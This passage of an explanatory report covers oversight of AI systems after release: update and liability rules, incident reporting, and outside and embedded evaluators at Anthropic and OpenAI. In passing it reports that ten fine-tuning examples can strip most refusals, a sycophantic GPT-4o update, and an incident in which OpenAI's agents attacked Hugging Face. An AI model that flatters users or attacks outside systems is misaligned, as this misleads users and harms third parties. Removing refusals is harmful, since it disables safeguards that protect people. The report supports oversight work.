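This spares small companies from documenting a model they didn't build, but computing power is a poor measure of how far behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues showed that ten training examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. A contractor who did this to a hospital's model would stay far below the threshold. The contractor may still become responsible for the complete system under the rules on high-risk AI, but only if the system is high-risk.

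### Software updates for cars and aircraft

Car regulators combine freezing with reassessment. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, covers software updates, and the EU has required all new cars to comply since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates and must check before each release whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, as new braking software may but a new navigation map usually doesn't, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or apply for a new one. If an update fails during installation, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

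The regulation also provides for an identification number for approved software, so that an inspector can check whether a car runs the approved version. Customers who rent language models often lack even such a number. For example, ten releases shared the name "deepseek-chat". The regulation's weak point is that the manufacturer decides which updates matter, and may overlook one that affects the brakes only indirectly.

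A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles adds an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety and requires reports on safety problems that occur in use. These duties continue after approval, so the authority can learn about faults that the original tests missed.

Aviation regulators prefer AI models that don't change after approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed afterwards, but not models that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also treats "learned" and "learning" systems separately, and favours starting with learned ones. Both documents are steps towards rules, and neither permanently bans systems that learn in operation.

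This caution makes statistical sense because, if each aircraft learned from its own flights, experience with one would become weaker and weaker evidence about the others.

### When manufacturer, modifier and user all contributed

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the robot's language model on a ward's notes so that it understands the staff's abbreviations. Afterwards the model reads "12A" as room 12. A hurried nurse confirms the order on the screen, and a patient in room 12 takes someone else's medicine. The manufacturer and the contractor can each blame someone else and be partly right. The manufacturer can say that its model passed every test before the contractor changed it. The contractor can say that the robot should have checked the patient's wristband, and both can point out that the nurse confirmed the order.

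If the robot is a high-risk system and the contractor's change was substantial, the AI Act treats the contractor as the provider of the modified robot. The original manufacturer is no longer this robot's provider but generally has to give the contractor the information and technical access it needs. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

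The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles much of the question of who compensates the patient, which the AI Act leaves open. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as if it had made the product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the bill among themselves.

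Britain has chosen a more direct approach for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a named company will answer for how each authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself, but will keep other duties, such as insuring it. The government aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. A 2018 law already lets an insurer refuse or reduce an owner's own claim if the accident happened because the owner altered the software in breach of the policy, or did not install an update that the owner knew or should have known was critical to safety.

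These laws mostly assign responsibility to whoever had control. That is fair, but in the hospital case nobody controlled the combination. The manufacturer had tested the model, the contractor had tested the abbreviations, and no one had tested the two together with the delivery system. The hospital should therefore agree in advance which company answers for the complete system after each change, and should not accept an update until that company has the evidence to do so.

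### What users can fairly be asked to check

User-driven assessment would be an unfair reason to blame users when the system fails. Nurses know things that the manufacturer doesn't, such as which patient moved this morning and which corridor is crowded at noon. They can confirm a room number, reject a plan that looks wrong and report odd behaviour.

But they can't reliably judge a formal requirement, as Siu's experiment showed. A nurse also can't discover a fault that occurs once in a thousand deliveries, or know that a supplier replaced a rented model overnight. A confirmation button doesn't usefully move these risks to the nurse, because the nurse can't control them.

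The hospital as an organisation can do more. It can keep a frozen copy of the old version if the supplier permits, repeat tests after an update and refuse changes that arrive without notice. It can do this only if the manufacturer supplies a simulator, a list of changes and a way to return to the previous version. A manufacturer that withholds these should carry more of the responsibility for what the hospital then misses.

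### Collecting reports from the people affected

A single nurse who sees the robot go to the wrong room can't tell an isolated mistake from the first sign of a bad update. To tell the two apart, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences to an administrator, who combines the reports over time. Certain patterns in the reports then lead to action. The administrator can be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a government agency.

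The models for this are the US systems for reporting problems in aviation and after vaccination. The vaccine system records the brand, the batch and what happened to the patient. If a condition is reported more often than expected, officials investigate whether the vaccine is the cause. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination.

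A rough calculation shows why it helps to combine reports from many hospitals. Suppose each hospital averages one wrong-room delivery every two months, and staff report all of them. One report from a single hospital this month is weak evidence of a problem, because about 39 per cent of months bring at least one by chance. Forty such hospitals would together average 20 reports a month. If they send in 40 in the month after an update, the rise is unlikely to be chance, which would produce that many in fewer than one month in 10,000 if incidents are independent.

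In practice, a newspaper story about the robots could double the number of reports without any increase in mistakes, and busy staff will leave many incidents unreported. A rise in reports is therefore a reason to investigate rather than a measure of the failure rate. Each report must also include the software version, or the administrator will mix the new version's faults with the old one's.

For AI, the evidence so far comes from informal complaints. Users' posts helped expose the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI's own checks had let through. But Dai and colleagues point out that social media mainly reveal problems that make popular posts. An AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments might repeatedly make mistakes about complications in pregnancy without any one doctor seeing enough cases to notice. They suggest that a hospital group could collect reports on such a tool and restrict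 its use in maternity care until the supplier fixes it. In June 2025 they knew of no such reporting system in mainstream use for AI, so the case for one still rests on an analogy with the success of reporting systems in medicine.

### Hiring an outside assessor

Reports arrive after something has gone wrong, but an outside assessor can look for weaknesses earlier and has less reason than the developer to overlook them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for such assessments and tried it on two real systems, one that tags documents for a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

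The assessor establishes who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then interviews those people using prepared questions. The assessor uses a scoring guide to compare both the development process and its results with good practice, and recommends improvements in a final report. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from an audit, which usually checks whether a finished system breaks a rule. Their assessor can return at several stages, and so could repeat the same procedure as the system is updated.

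The procedure identified problems specific to each system, and six experts who reviewed it were broadly positive. But the researchers who designed the procedure also ran the trials, and they describe the evidence as early. They did not try to show that a better process causes better results, which would take long studies across many organisations. The trials are a reason for a hospital to try an outside assessment, but not to pay more for a robot because it has had one.

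### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside assessors usually see an AI model only when it is nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Tests of the finished model could not have prevented the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can reveal.

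METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already tried assessing companies as a whole. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside these companies over one month. In autumn 2026, companies went further and let assessors work on their premises.

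Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR staff access like that of employees. It said it wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

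OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, first assessment | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | About 15 interviews; internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI | Anthropic can redact anything that is not public; METR can disclose that it did so and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
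| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning; selected internal safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

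The figures for METR's first assessment come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The terms for the other two come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the agreements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

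OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

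The rule on conversations matters because employees often know where the problems are. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still say so. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, including failures that the company's tests missed.

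These terms still improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. A company with that power can keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public altogether. Under the new terms, the company can remove evidence, but readers can learn that something is missing.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways.

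The same work provides the best evidence that reviewers with inside access can catch something. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which METR could read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

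No outsider with only the public report could have found this discrepancy. An earlier review also seems to have had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report along the lines the two had discussed. But these corrections to documents don't show that an embedded assessor has yet stopped a dangerous model or a bad update. The OpenAI pilots can't show this yet either, because Transluce's access is just beginning and Apollo's work will run into 2027.

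Reviews can also be too slow. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it described. A hospital that rents a model could receive several updates in that time. Embedded assessors can shorten the delay by watching a model during training, but only if they are allowed to publish promptly and the company tells them about every significant change.

Independence also depends on who pays the assessor and who chooses it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment apart from free use of the company's models. Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)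 acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what assessors should see or how they should report. It also says that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Until there are such standards, the most useful thing an assessor can publish alongside its findings is a list of what it asked to see and what the company refused to show it. Readers can then judge whether an assessor that reports no problems had enough access to find them. Transluce has promised to publish such a list, and to give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
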